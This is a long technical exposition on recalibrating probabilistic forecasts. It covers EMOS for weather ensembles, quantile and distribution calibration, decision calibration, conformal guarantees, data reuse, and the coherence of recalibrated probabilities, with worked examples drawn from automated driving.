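Weather centres run a model several times with different starting conditions or settings, as *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) explains. The resulting forecasts form an ensemble, whose spread estimates the uncertainty but is often too small. In 2005, Tilmann Gneiting and other statisticians proposed ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) to correct this. *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026) calls EMOS one of the most widely used methods of its kind.

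In its basic form, EMOS turns an ensemble with mean m and variance s² into the normal distribution

Y ~ N(a + b·m, c + d·s²)

The numbers a and b correct the forecast's centre, while c and d, which cannot be negative, correct its width. If the ensemble's spread carries no information about the size of the error, the fit should bring d close to zero, giving every forecast nearly the same variance, c. If the spread is informative but too small by a constant factor, the correction to the width comes mostly from d.

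The engineer chooses the four numbers that give the lowest average CRPS on past forecasts and outcomes. For a normal distribution the integral in the CRPS has a closed form, which makes this quick:

CRPS(N(μ, σ²), y) = σ · { z·[2Φ(z) − 1] + 2φ(z) − 1/√π }, where z = (y − μ)/σ

Here φ is the standard normal density.

For example, an ensemble of temperature forecasts might have mean 10 °C and variance 1, and the fit might give a = −0.5, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 1.5. These values mean that the model has been forecasting temperatures half a degree too high and that its ensembles have been too narrow. The corrected forecast is N(9.5, 2.5), with mean −0.5 + 10 = 9.5 and variance 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. The chance of more than 12.5 °C rises from 0.6% to 2.9%, even though the mean falls.

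The correction lowers the CRPS from 1.45 to 0.90 if the temperature turns out to be 8 °C, but raises it from 0.23 to 0.43 if the temperature is exactly 10 °C. Fitting by minimum CRPS means choosing the correction that gives the lowest average CRPS over all the past cases.

For an outcome far from the centre, the CRPS of a normal forecast is close to |y − μ| − σ/√π, so it grows roughly linearly with the error, whereas the logarithmic score grows with the square of the error. A minimum-CRPS fit is therefore less sensitive to one faulty measurement, but it also limits the influence of a few rare, very large errors on the corrected width.

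EMOS assumes a normal distribution, which often doesn't fit. Rainfall is never negative and is often exactly zero, so *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) uses a skewed distribution that puts some probability exactly at zero. The gap between a car and an obstacle can't be negative either, so a normal distribution cut off at zero would be a natural choice there.

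### One map against parameters that respond to each case

Quantile recalibration can correct any shape of error, including a skewed one, but it applies the same map to every forecast. Two forecasts that give an event the same cumulative probability get the same corrected probability, however narrow or wide each forecast is. EMOS assumes a shape for the forecast distribution and lets the correction depend on the ensemble's spread.

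To show the difference, this example keeps c = 1 and d = 1.5, sets the bias to zero (a = 0, b = 1), and assumes that real temperatures follow the EMOS distributions. The event is a temperature at least two ensemble standard deviations above the ensemble mean.

| Ensemble variance | EMOS variance | Chance of the event, raw ensemble (as a normal) | Chance of the event, EMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.375 | 2.3% | 19.7% |
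| 1 | 2.5 | 2.3% | 10.3% |
| 4 | 7 | 2.3% | 6.5% |

If the three kinds of day are equally common, quantile recalibration replaces 2.3% with the average, 12.2%, on all of them. This figure is nearly double the true risk for the widest ensembles and well below it for the narrowest ones.

A still simpler method than EMOS multiplies every standard deviation by one factor. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, proposed it as the counterpart of temperature scaling. For normal forecasts, the factor s with the best logarithmic score satisfies

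s² = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − μᵢ)²/σᵢ²

which is the average squared error measured in the model's own standard deviations. The means stay where they were. Levi and colleagues report that this did as well in their tests as the much more complex quantile method. On the three kinds of day in the table, though, it would make the same mistake, since it too widens every forecast in the same proportion.

### Coverage on average

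Quantile recalibration is meant to make PIT values uniform, but the unfocused forecaster's PIT values already are. Its ideal recalibration map is therefore R(p) = p, which would leave each of its wrong forecasts unchanged.

Levi and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which the stated uncertainty is random noise unrelated to the outcome. The outcome Y follows a standard normal distribution. For each forecast, the model draws a number z independently from the same distribution and issues a Cauchy distribution (bell-shaped, with very heavy tails) centred on zero with width |z|. The PIT value depends only on the ratio Y/|z|, which follows a Cauchy distribution of width 1 because Y and z are independent standard normal variables. The PIT values are therefore exactly uniform.

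The true chance that Y exceeds 2 is always 2.3%. This model assigns it a probability below 0.8% in about one forecast in 25, and above 25% in about one in 22. The model still fully meets the standard that quantile recalibration aims for.

The problem also arises with less unusual choices than the Cauchy distribution. Quantile recalibration can make almost any model look calibrated, because the fitted map matches the calibration set whatever the forecasts are. Levi and colleagues confirmed this with a network trained on 50,000 simulated cases. They attached random standard deviations to its predictions, and after recalibration these passed the pooled test.

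They propose a different definition for models that state a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Among all the cases with the same stated σ, the average squared error should be σ²:

E[(Y − μ)² | σ] = σ²

An engineer can check this kind of calibration by sorting cases by stated σ and comparing the actual error with σ in each group. Randomly assigned values of σ fail because the actual error is about the same in every group. But a model that states the same σ every time can pass, so Levi and colleagues also report how much the stated values vary. The definition also covers only the typical size of the error, not the shape of its distribution, which a verifier needs to calculate the chance of a gap under two metres.

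Pursuing average coverage can even do harm. *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods* (Liu, Cai and Li, 2023) gives an example in which a known quantity x is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is drawn uniformly between 0 and x. The task is to issue an upper limit that holds 90% of the time and is as low as possible on average. The best answer by that standard is x when x is at most 0.9, and zero otherwise. The limit then always holds except in the most variable tenth of cases, where it never does. Quantile recalibration alone would not produce this limit, because it does not search for the sharpest forecast, but selecting models by average coverage and sharpness rewards this kind of behaviour.

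### What recalibration does for groups

Chung, Char and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Pinball Loss*, distinguish levels of calibration by which cases they average over. Average calibration pools all cases, as the PIT histogram does. Group calibration requires the predicted quantiles to be right within each of several groups chosen in advance, such as night driving and day driving. Adversarial group calibration requires this for every group that makes up a non-zero share of cases. Individual calibration requires it for every input, which no finite dataset can verify without further assumptions.

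They then tested quantile recalibration on eight standard datasets, with a neural network that already predicted quantiles. In the table, the calibration error is the average gap between stated and observed frequencies. A lower spread means sharper forecasts. (All figures are multiplied by 100.)

| Dataset | Average calibration error, before → after | Spread, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 3.7 → 3.1 | 18.1 → 26.3 |
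| Power | 2.2 → 1.0 | 21.0 → 20.6 |
| Wine | 5.0 → 2.6 | 41.4 → 50.5 |
| Yacht | 7.5 → 4.7 | 4.5 → 5.6 |
| Naval | 4.7 → 1.3 | 28.4 → 21.9 |
| Energy | 4.3 → 3.8 | 5.1 → 6.9 |
| Boston | 6.9 → 5.4 | 20.3 → 30.8 |
| Kin8nm | 2.9 → 1.1 | 16.9 → 20.6 |

Average calibration improved on every dataset, and the forecasts became less sharp on six of them. The error in the worst group hardly changed, except on the Naval data. Chung and colleagues take this as a sign that improving average calibration did not bring the forecasts closer to the true distribution for each input. They saw the same pattern with the other models they tried.

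Calibrating a forecast that is narrower than the real uncertainty means widening it, as Kuleshov and colleagues had said in their paper, so the loss of sharpness is not much of an objection by itself. Much of the widening also appears to have been justified, judging by the pinball loss, a proper score for quantiles that penalizes errors on one side of the quantile more than errors on the other. After recalibration, it improved on six datasets and stayed level on two.

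The result for groups is more troubling, but small groups show sizeable errors by chance even when a model is perfect, so any real gain is harder to see. Chung and colleagues call the overall evidence inconclusive. They recommend recalibration to people who mainly care about average calibration, but not as a dependable way to approach the true distribution. That seems the right reading for a safety case, because passengers in a car at night need forecasts that are calibrated for night driving, not just on average.

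Recalibration also worsened the coverage of central intervals, such as the one between the 5% and 95% quantiles, on six of the eight datasets. This can happen even when each quantile improves. Suppose 8% of outcomes fall below the 5% quantile and 98% below the 95% quantile. The two errors cancel, and the interval contains the correct 90%. If recalibration brings the figures to 6% and 94%, both are closer to their targets, but the interval now contains only 88%. An engineer who needs a particular interval should therefore check that interval's coverage directly.

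### Distribution calibration

Song, Diethe and colleagues (2019) respond to the criticism in *Distribution Calibration for Regression* with a stricter standard called distribution calibration. This standard, also known as auto-calibration, requires that across all cases where the model predicts a given distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution.

Because a model may issue each distribution only once, they borrow data from similar forecasts. They start from a family of maps with three parameters:

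R(q) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α ln q − β ln(1 − q) + γ)))

The map leaves every probability unchanged when α = β = 1 and γ = 0. Values of α and β below 1 widen the forecast, values above 1 narrow it, and γ shifts it up or down. For example, setting α = β = 0.5 and γ = 0 turns the stated 95% quantile into the 81% quantile. A Gaussian process (a statistical method that fits smooth functions and tracks their uncertainty) predicts the three parameters from the forecast's mean and standard deviation. The map can therefore vary widely across forecasts, though similar forecasts get similar maps.

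In one simulation, half of the points lie around a rising line and half around a flat one, so for large inputs the outcomes form two separate clusters. Ordinary linear regression draws a line between them and puts the most probability where few outcomes fall. Its PIT values are still nearly uniform, so quantile recalibration barely changes the forecast. Song and colleagues' method recovers the two clusters. A similar problem arises in driving when the vehicle ahead will either brake or drive on, because a forecast centred on mild braking describes neither outcome.

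On real data, the advantage depends on the score. Song and colleagues made 24 comparisons, combining six datasets with four kinds of model. The most detailed version of their method improved the logarithmic score in 20 of them, whereas quantile recalibration with isotonic regression made it worse in 17. This is partly because isotonic regression produces jagged densities, which the logarithmic score penalizes heavily. Their method improved the pinball loss, which does not require a density, in 20 comparisons, and isotonic recalibration improved it in 18. They fitted all the maps on the same data as the models, so the experiment provides little evidence of how either method performs with a separate calibration set.

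EMOS is a much cruder version of the same idea, with four numbers in place of a Gaussian process. Another simple option is to map the stated variance to the squared error with isotonic regression. Pernot (2023), in *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression*, examined 13,885 molecular energy predictions recalibrated this way and found only 138 different uncertainties. With so many ties, the result of a calibration test that sorts the cases by uncertainty can depend on the order in which they were stored.

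Even perfect distribution calibration only makes a forecast right on average across the situations in which the model issues it. If the model gives the same distribution of gaps on wet and dry roads, the correction can only be right for the mixture. Liu and colleagues condition on the situation itself by using the model's errors in nearby calibration cases. They prove that the estimated quantiles approach the true ones for each input if those quantiles change smoothly and a few other conditions hold. The mean squared error of the estimate shrinks at the rate n^(−2/(d+2)), apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of calibration cases and d is the number of input variables. They also prove that no method can do better in general. With one input, halving the error takes about three times as much data. With ten inputs, far fewer than a car's sensors supply, it takes 64 times as much.

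### Weather models learned from data

Weather forecasting has recently become a large test of these methods on machine-learned models. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts now runs a learned system, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one. Some versions of AIFS produce a single forecast, which *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) turns into a distribution by statistical correction. Other versions learn to produce ensembles by minimising the CRPS.

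So far, training on a proper score has not made recalibration unnecessary. According to *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026), Kocsis and Baran found that both EMOS and quantile regression, which fits each quantile separately, improved the wind-speed forecasts of the CRPS-trained version. EMOS improved them more, especially for the nearest days.

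Asch and colleagues studied three leading models: GenCast from Google DeepMind, the ensemble version of AIFS, and NeuralGCM, which combines a physical core with learned parts. They compared temperature and rainfall forecasts for 2022 to 2024 with recorded weather worldwide. The raw ensembles were mostly too narrow, so their intervals missed more often than they should have. EMOS generally reduced this problem, but it does not guarantee coverage.

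Their own method does have one. It adds a margin to both ends of each interval and adjusts the margin as outcomes come in. For a 90% interval and a step size η, each miss widens the margin by 0.9η and each success narrows it by 0.1η, so one miss balances nine successes. Adding up the steps over T forecasts gives

share of misses = 10% + (final margin − initial margin)/(ηT)

As long as the margin stays within limits, the last term shrinks toward zero over time, whatever the weather. For example, if the step is 0.1 °C and the margin has grown by 1 °C over 1,000 forecasts, 11% of forecasts miss. In the experiments, average coverage came within one percentage point of the target within days, and the CRPS barely changed.

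Asch and colleagues run the correction separately for each place, variable and forecast range, which makes the guarantee much more specific than one for the whole globe. At any one place, though, the guarantee is still an average over time. A 90% interval for Chicago can contain 90% of outcomes over three years but miss far more than 10% of them during heat waves.

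## Which guarantees does recalibration improve, and which does it leave alone?

A recalibration map can change the probability attached to a forecast, so it improves guarantees about the probabilities themselves, such as the average loss from decisions based on them. Its only input is the model's forecast, so it can't separate two situations that received the same forecast. Recalibration therefore doesn't improve guarantees that depend on telling dangerous cases from safe ones. The guarantees of conformal prediction hold whether or not the probabilities are calibrated, provided the engineer fits the map on separate data.

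### Where a forecast's errors come from

For a yes/no event Y, let S be the model's forecast and C the frequency of the event among cases with that forecast. Let Q be the true probability of the event given all the model's inputs. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split the expected Brier score into three terms:

E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

The first term is miscalibration. The second is the information lost when the model reduces its inputs to a single number, so that cases with different risks get the same forecast. The last is the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew Q. Every proper scoring rule has a similar split.

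Recalibration replaces S with g(S). The best possible map, g(S) = C, brings the first term to zero, but recalibration can't reduce the other two terms.

In one example, half of all cases have a true risk of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, but the model always forecasts 0.5. The event happens in half of all cases, so the model is perfectly calibrated, yet it does not distinguish between the two groups. The table adds two other models for comparison.

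| Forecasts for the 0.9 and 0.1 groups | Miscalibration | Information lost | Irreducible | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

Recalibration can lower the second model's score to 0.09, the best possible with these inputs. It cannot improve the first model's score, although the first model is the only one of the three that would pass a calibration test.

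The third model ranks the groups backwards. An unrestricted map could reverse the order of its forecasts, but isotonic regression cannot, so it pools them at 0.5. Pooling removes the miscalibration of 0.36 but creates an information loss of 0.16. A map can therefore increase the second term, information loss, by giving the same output to forecasts that should have different ones.

A calibration plot shows only the first term. Estimating the second requires an approximation of Q, for instance from a much more powerful reference model. The third term is irreducible only for the given inputs. For example, if a car gets a sensor that detects ice, some of what was irreducible becomes predictable.

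### Decisions based on the forecast

Suppose a car must decide whether to slow down in case the vehicle ahead brakes hard. Slowing down has a loss of 1. Keeping its speed has a loss of 20 if the vehicle ahead brakes hard and 0 otherwise, so slowing down has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of hard braking is above 5%.

The model forecasts 4% at a set of moments when the true frequency is 10%. The car keeps its speed at an expected cost of 0.8, but the actual average cost is 2. After recalibration the forecast is 10%, so the car slows down and the cost is 1, as expected. Recalibration improved both the decision and the estimate of its cost.

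This works because, among cases with a calibrated forecast of p, the event happens with frequency p. The average loss from any action chosen on the basis of p therefore equals the loss calculated from p. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the corresponding theorem that the best way to turn calibrated forecasts into actions is to treat them as the true probabilities.

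With many classes, the same promise requires distribution calibration, and the data needed to achieve that can grow exponentially with the number of classes. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, proposed a weaker requirement called decision calibration. It fixes a set of loss functions in advance and requires, for every loss ℓ in the set and every decision rule δ that is optimal for some loss in the set, that

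E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p))]

Here p is the forecast, Ŷ is an outcome drawn from it, and Y is the real outcome. The left side is the loss the model predicts and the right side is the loss that occurs. If the two sides always match, decision makers whose loss is in the set know their average loss in advance. They also can't lower it by using a rule designed for another loss in the set.

Some familiar kinds of calibration are special cases of decision calibration. One is calibration of the top class's probability, which the expected calibration error (ECE) measures. It is decision calibration for someone who either names a class or takes a fixed loss for answering "I don't know". Deciding whether a car should brake or steer is a different problem, so a low ECE guarantees little about the losses from that decision.

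If there are K possible actions, a decision rule divides the forecasts into K regions, one for each action. Decision calibration then requires the average forecast in each region to match the average outcome. Zhao and colleagues achieve this approximately as follows:

1. Find the division into K regions with the largest total gap between forecasts and outcomes.
2. Shift the forecasts in each region by that region's average gap.
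3. Repeat until no division has a total gap above a tolerance ε.

The method needs at most on the order of K/ε² rounds, and the amount of data it needs grows only polynomially with the number of actions and classes. One experiment used images of skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses, where a hospital decides whether to treat. The actual loss was generally much greater than the predicted loss before the correction, but the two almost matched afterwards. Temperature scaling was applied first in all the experiments, so this improvement was in addition to its effect. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the benefit was smaller and the method overfitted more easily.

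Decision calibration has several limits that matter for safety:

- **It is an average over all cases.** As Zhao and colleagues warn, a hospital cannot use it to promise any one patient a low expected loss. A constant forecast equal to the overall frequencies satisfies it perfectly.
- **It covers only rules that depend on the forecast alone.** A car that also reacts directly to a wet road falls outside the guarantee. Zhao and colleagues also assume that the decision does not affect the outcome, which is false for a transition model used in planning.
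- **The permitted error grows with the largest loss.** If ε is 0.01 and a collision costs 10,000, the predicted cost of a decision can be wrong by 100, as much as a 1% risk of collision would cost.

Checking the condition can also require many cases. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) proves that the number needed grows at least as fast as the square root of the outcome's dimension when decision makers always take the action that looks best.

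The calibration decision loss is the most that any decision maker could lose by trusting the forecasts, across all tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1 rather than a chosen set of losses. According to *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025), even a rough estimate of it from forecasts and outcomes is computationally intractable. Comparing the forecasts only with corrections from a restricted family can make the problem manageable. For suitable families, a single correction does about as well on every proper score as the family's best correction for that score. This gives rigorous guarantees for some widely used recalibration methods, but they don't cover improvements from corrections outside the family.

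### Ranking

A strictly increasing map keeps the order of the cases, so every alarm rule based on a threshold remains available. In the braking example, the engineer could have made the same decisions without recalibration by setting a threshold below 4% on the original forecast, but recalibration shows where to set it.

Recalibrating with a strictly increasing map doesn't change the trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms. If catching 95% of hard braking means false alarms in 30% of ordinary moments before recalibration, it still will afterward. A map with flat steps, like the ones isotonic regression produces, removes some of the available trade-offs because no threshold can separate cases on the same step.

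Temperature scaling is a strictly increasing map when there are two classes, but with three or more it preserves only the order of the classes within each case. Suppose one image gets 9% for "pedestrian" and 91% for "vehicle", and another gets 10% for "pedestrian" and 45% each for "vehicle" and "cyclist". At a temperature of 2, the pedestrian probabilities become about 24% and 19%, so their order reverses. An alarm with a threshold on the rescaled pedestrian probability can therefore flag a set of images that no threshold on the original probability would select.

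### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that does not depend on the model's probabilities being right. In its simplest form, split conformal prediction, an engineer who wants a lower limit on the gap ahead would do the following:

1. Take n held-out cases and calculate an error score for each, such as the forecast gap minus the actual gap.
2. Sort the scores and find the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
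3. For a new case, subtract q from the forecast gap to get the lower limit.

With 99 cases and α = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest score. If q is three metres and the model forecasts a gap of 12 metres, the lower limit is nine metres.

The proof assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the 99 others, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). The score therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, and whenever it is, the limit holds. The argument works for any scoring rule, as long as the engineer fixed that rule without using these cases.

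The guarantee still holds after recalibration because a model combined with a recalibration map fitted on other data is still a fixed rule. A better map may give tighter limits, but the error rate stays at 5% or less even with a poor one.

Fitting the map on the same 99 cases invalidates the argument, because the map then depends on their outcomes but not on the new case's. A flexible enough map could reproduce all 99 outcomes exactly. Every score would then be zero, so q would be zero too, and the "95%" limit could fail most of the time.

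### A routing experiment

In *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) tested how recalibration affects a conformal guarantee. They used 35 datasets, each with 2,000 configurations of a neural network, and predicted the accuracy each configuration would reach. A random forest of 1,500 trees did this well but took a lot of computation to run. A single decision tree took less computation and was easier to interpret.

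A third model, the gate, estimated for each input the probability that the single tree would be good enough, meaning that its error would exceed the forest's by no more than a set tolerance. The system used the tree when this probability was above a threshold. Uddin and colleagues chose the threshold on about 300 separate cases, aiming for at most 20% violations (inputs where the tree wasn't good enough) among those sent to the tree. The method was meant to have at most a 10% chance of missing this target.

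They then recalibrated the gate with maps fitted on another part of the data, including beta calibration, a three-parameter map for yes/no probabilities. Coverage is the share of inputs sent to the tree, and violations are given as a share of those inputs. The first three columns of figures are for a tolerance of 0.5.

| Correction | Calibration error | Coverage | Violations | Coverage at a tolerance of 1.0 |
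|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling only | 0.215 | 0.243 | 0.059 | 0.446 |
| Beta calibration | 0.066 | 0.243 | 0.059 | 0.421 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.077 | 0.243 | 0.059 | 0.421 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.050 | 0.216 | 0.043 | 0.398 |

Beta calibration removed more than two thirds of the calibration error without changing coverage or violations, as theory predicts for a strictly increasing map. The method picks its threshold from the scores, so the threshold moves with them and the system sends the same inputs to the tree. Isotonic regression had the lowest calibration error but also reduced coverage, probably because its flat steps left fewer thresholds to choose from.

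The drop in coverage at the higher tolerance is harder to explain. Uddin and colleagues suggest that recalibration lowered the scores of some borderline inputs, but a strictly increasing map would have lowered the threshold to match. Ties, or fitted maps that were not strictly increasing on some datasets, seem more likely causes.

The 5.9% violation figure also looks better than it should. Elsewhere, Uddin and colleagues report a mean of 15% for the same setting. The two figures are consistent if the lower one counts datasets where the system never used the tree as having no violations, because the system used the tree on only about 14 of the 35 datasets. Both averages are below the 20% target.

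Coverage was limited mainly by the gate's ranking. At a tolerance of 1.0, the tree was good enough for 74% of inputs, but the system used it for only 45%. Given one suitable and one unsuitable input, the gate scored the suitable one higher only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Recalibration can't repair this loss of information.

The experiment included another conformal method, which misapplied a valid guarantee. It predicted how much worse the tree would be than the forest, added a conformal margin, and used the tree if the resulting upper limit was within the tolerance. The limits were valid on average over all inputs, but the method used the tree only on inputs with limits within the tolerance. It exceeded the 20% target for violations in 56% of the combinations of dataset and tolerance where it used the tree at all, compared with 12% for the gate. A more flexible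 prediction model raised the 56% to 72%.

The same could happen in a car. Suppose a lower limit on the gap fails at five moments out of 100, and the car relies on the limit at only 20 of those 100 moments. All five failures could be among those 20, and the limit would then fail 25% of the times the car relies on it.

### Fitting, selecting and certifying

An engineer may use held-out data to fit a recalibration map, select a setting such as an alarm threshold, and certify the result. Using the same cases for more than one of these steps can invalidate the certificate.

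Suppose ten settings all have a true failure rate of 5%, and the engineer tests each on 200 cases. If their results were independent, the lowest of the ten observed rates would average less than 3%. The engineer would pick that setting and report a rate far below the true 5%, even though each of the ten estimates was sound on its own.

Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, analyse this problem for losses between 0 and some maximum B. For a setting chosen in advance, they estimate the expected loss on a new case as

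n/(n + 1) × (average loss on n cases) + B/(n + 1)

The second term allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. If the cases are exchangeable, this estimate is never too low when averaged over possible calibration sets. Choosing the setting after looking at the estimates breaks the exchangeability, because it favours settings that happened to do well on those cases.

Their remedy is to split the data at random, select the setting on one half and calculate the estimate on the other. The guarantee holds again because the second half wasn't used to choose the setting. The drawback is that the estimate rests on a smaller sample. With a 5% failure rate, the formula gives 5.5% on all 200 cases and 5.9% on 100. The random error of the estimate also grows by about 40%.

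The routing experiment has a weakness of this kind. Uddin and colleagues try thresholds from the lowest upwards and accept the first one that passes a statistical test with a 10% error rate, all on the same data. They justify this by fixed-sequence testing, which needs no correction for multiple tests because it stops at the first failure. Their search instead continues through failures until a threshold passes. With 20 independent tests of bad thresholds, the chance that at least one would pass is 88%. Their tests overlap heavily, so the real figure is lower, but their argument doesn't establish that it is at most 10%.

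In their results, the gate exceeded a 10% target for violations in 21% of the combinations where it used the tree, and a 5% target in 36%. They attribute this to the small number of cases above the strictest thresholds and to the borderline combinations that remain in the count. The uncorrected search may also have contributed. The comparison of recalibration maps is less affected because every map went through the same search.

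When labelled data are scarce, splitting them leaves few cases for each part. Cross-fitting instead divides the data into several parts and corrects each part with a map fitted on the others. *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) tested the extreme form, which leaves out one case at a time, by using a recalibrated model to estimate a population average from a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones. With 20 labelled cases and an isotonic map fitted on those same cases, the 95% intervals contained the true average only 81% to 87% of the time. Leaving each case out of the fit used to correct it raised this to between 90% and 93%, with wider intervals.

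They also prove that reuse becomes harmless for linear and isotonic maps as the labelled sample grows. That result applies to estimates of an average, so it does not justify reusing data to set a conformal threshold, whose guarantee is supposed to hold at any sample size.

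## Do recalibrated probabilities still obey the laws of probability?

Recalibrated probabilities obey the laws of probability if the engineer corrects a fixed list of events consistently and calculates every other probability from the results. Applying the same recalibration map to every event breaks those laws unless the map leaves every probability unchanged. If the model predicts several variables, correcting each one separately doesn't determine how often their dangerous values occur together.

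A set of probabilities is coherent if none is negative, an event that is certain to happen has probability 1, and the probability that one of several mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose a model divides the possible gaps ahead of a car into five ranges and gives each a probability of 0.2. If a recalibration map turns 0.2 into 0.3, the five recalibrated probabilities sum to 1.5. A verifier could then calculate the probability that the gap falls outside the nearest range as 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 or as 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, so a proof cannot rely on these probabilities.

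### One map for every event

Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, proved that this problem affects every map except the one that leaves all probabilities alone. They make four assumptions:

- The corrected probability f(p) depends only on the original probability p, and not on which event it belongs to.
- The original probabilities are coherent.
- The corrected probabilities are coherent.
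- For every whole number n, there are n mutually exclusive events that cover all possibilities and have an original probability of 1/n each.

The proof is short. The n equally likely events all get the corrected probability f(1/n), and these must sum to 1:

n · f(1/n) = 1, so f(1/n) = 1/n

Now combine k of these events into one. Its original probability is k/n, and its corrected probability must be the sum of the k corrected parts:

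f(k/n) = k · f(1/n) = k/n

So f leaves every fraction unchanged. If the forecast is continuous, f leaves all other probabilities unchanged too. An event of probability p contains events whose probabilities are fractions just below p and lies inside events whose probabilities are fractions just above p, so f(p) must equal p.

A continuous forecast also satisfies the last assumption, since cutting its range at the right quantiles gives n equally likely intervals for any n. A forecast of rain or no rain is too coarse for that, so a map can turn 0.8 into 0.7 and 0.2 into 0.3 without contradiction. But Kadane and Fischhoff point out that an event of probability 0.2 can be treated as 200 out of 1,000 equally likely events. The contradiction returns if the map must also cover those finer events.

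The 0.3 in the five-range example can only have come from counting some events and leaving others out. Exactly one range contains the true gap each time, so if the engineer counts all five events in every case, exactly 20% of them will happen, however bad the model is. The same is true of the ten possible pairs of ranges, which have a probability of 0.4 each, because four of the ten pairs always include the true range. Perhaps the engineer counted only the nearest range. In that case the right correction is to raise that range's probability to 0.3 and share the remaining 0.7 among the other four.

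The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld published an early version of the theorem in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985). He concluded that a survey of forecasts is useless for recalibration unless one considers how its questions are connected.

Kadane and Fischhoff were writing about human judgement, where the original probabilities are often incoherent. That makes a single recalibration map possible in principle, but they doubted it would work reliably. When people choose between two answers and state their confidence, they tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so a correction learned from one kind of question can worsen calibration on the other.

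A trained model's predictive distribution is normally coherent by construction, so to keep it coherent, recalibration must take into account what the event is as well as its stated probability. Kadane and Fischhoff give two examples. If a forecaster predicts rain too often, it is reasonable to lower an 80% chance of rain to 70% and raise the matching 20% chance of no rain to 30%, but not to lower every 80% probability to 70%. An overconfident forecaster may also put the 25% and 75% quantiles too close together. The stated probabilities of the outcome falling between them and outside them are both 50%, but the first should be lowered and the second raised.

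### Correcting thresholds

Quantile recalibration applies its map R only to events of the form "Y is at most y". All other probabilities follow by addition and subtraction:

P(a < Y ≤ b) = R(F(b)) − R(F(a))

If R is continuous and rises from 0 to 1 without ever falling, R(F(y)) is a proper cumulative distribution function, so the recalibrated probabilities obey the laws of probability. Two events with the same original probability can still get different recalibrated probabilities. The table uses R(p) = Φ(½Φ⁻¹(p)), the map for a normal forecast whose standard deviation is half what it should be.

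| Event | Original probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| Y is below the model's 5% quantile | 5% | 20.5% |
| Y is between the 47.5% and 52.5% quantiles | 5% | 2.5% |
| Y is between the 25% and 75% quantiles | 50% | 26% |
| Y is outside the 25% and 75% quantiles | 50% | 74% |

This is what widening a forecast should do. The tails gain probability and the middle loses it.

Coherence is easy to lose if the engineer fits a separate correction at each threshold. Suppose x is the forecast gap in metres, and two logistic regressions (which model the log odds of an event as a straight line) give

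- log odds of a gap of at most 2 metres = 1 − 0.5x
- log odds of a gap of at most 5 metres = 2 − 0.7x

At a forecast of 4 metres, the recalibrated probabilities of a gap under 2 metres and under 5 metres are 27% and 31%, which are consistent. At a forecast of 10 metres, they are 1.8% and 0.7%, so the probability of a gap between 2 and 5 metres would be −1.1%.

Weather forecasters have met this problem with rainfall. Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2013), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling*, report that separate regressions for each threshold frequently fail to give a valid distribution. They describe a remedy that Daniel Wilks proposed in 2009, which is to use one formula for all thresholds:

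log odds of at most y = a + b·x + h(y)

where h always increases with y. The slope b is the same at every threshold, so the lines are parallel and can't cross. The price is some flexibility, because the forecast x now has to have the same effect on the log odds of light rain as on those of heavy rain.

### Correcting classes

Temperature scaling also gives a coherent result, because the softmax function makes the corrected probabilities sum to 1. But the result depends on the list of classes. For example, a camera system might give an object a 0.5 chance of being a vehicle, 0.25 a cyclist and 0.25 a pedestrian. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results.

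| List of classes | Vehicle | Cyclist or pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Three classes | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Cyclist and pedestrian merged first | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both answers are coherent, so the laws of probability give no reason to prefer either. An engineer would have to test which list gives better probabilities on held-out data, and the best temperature may differ between the two lists.

The effect can be much larger for rare classes. Splitting a class into m equal parts multiplies its total weight by m^(1 − 1/T), before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the system gives "something unusual" a probability of 1% and "ordinary vehicle" 99%. At T = 2, the unusual class rises to 9%. If the designers had divided it into 100 equally likely kinds of unusual object, the same temperature would raise their total to 50%. At temperatures below 1, a finer list makes the rare class's total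 probability fall further.

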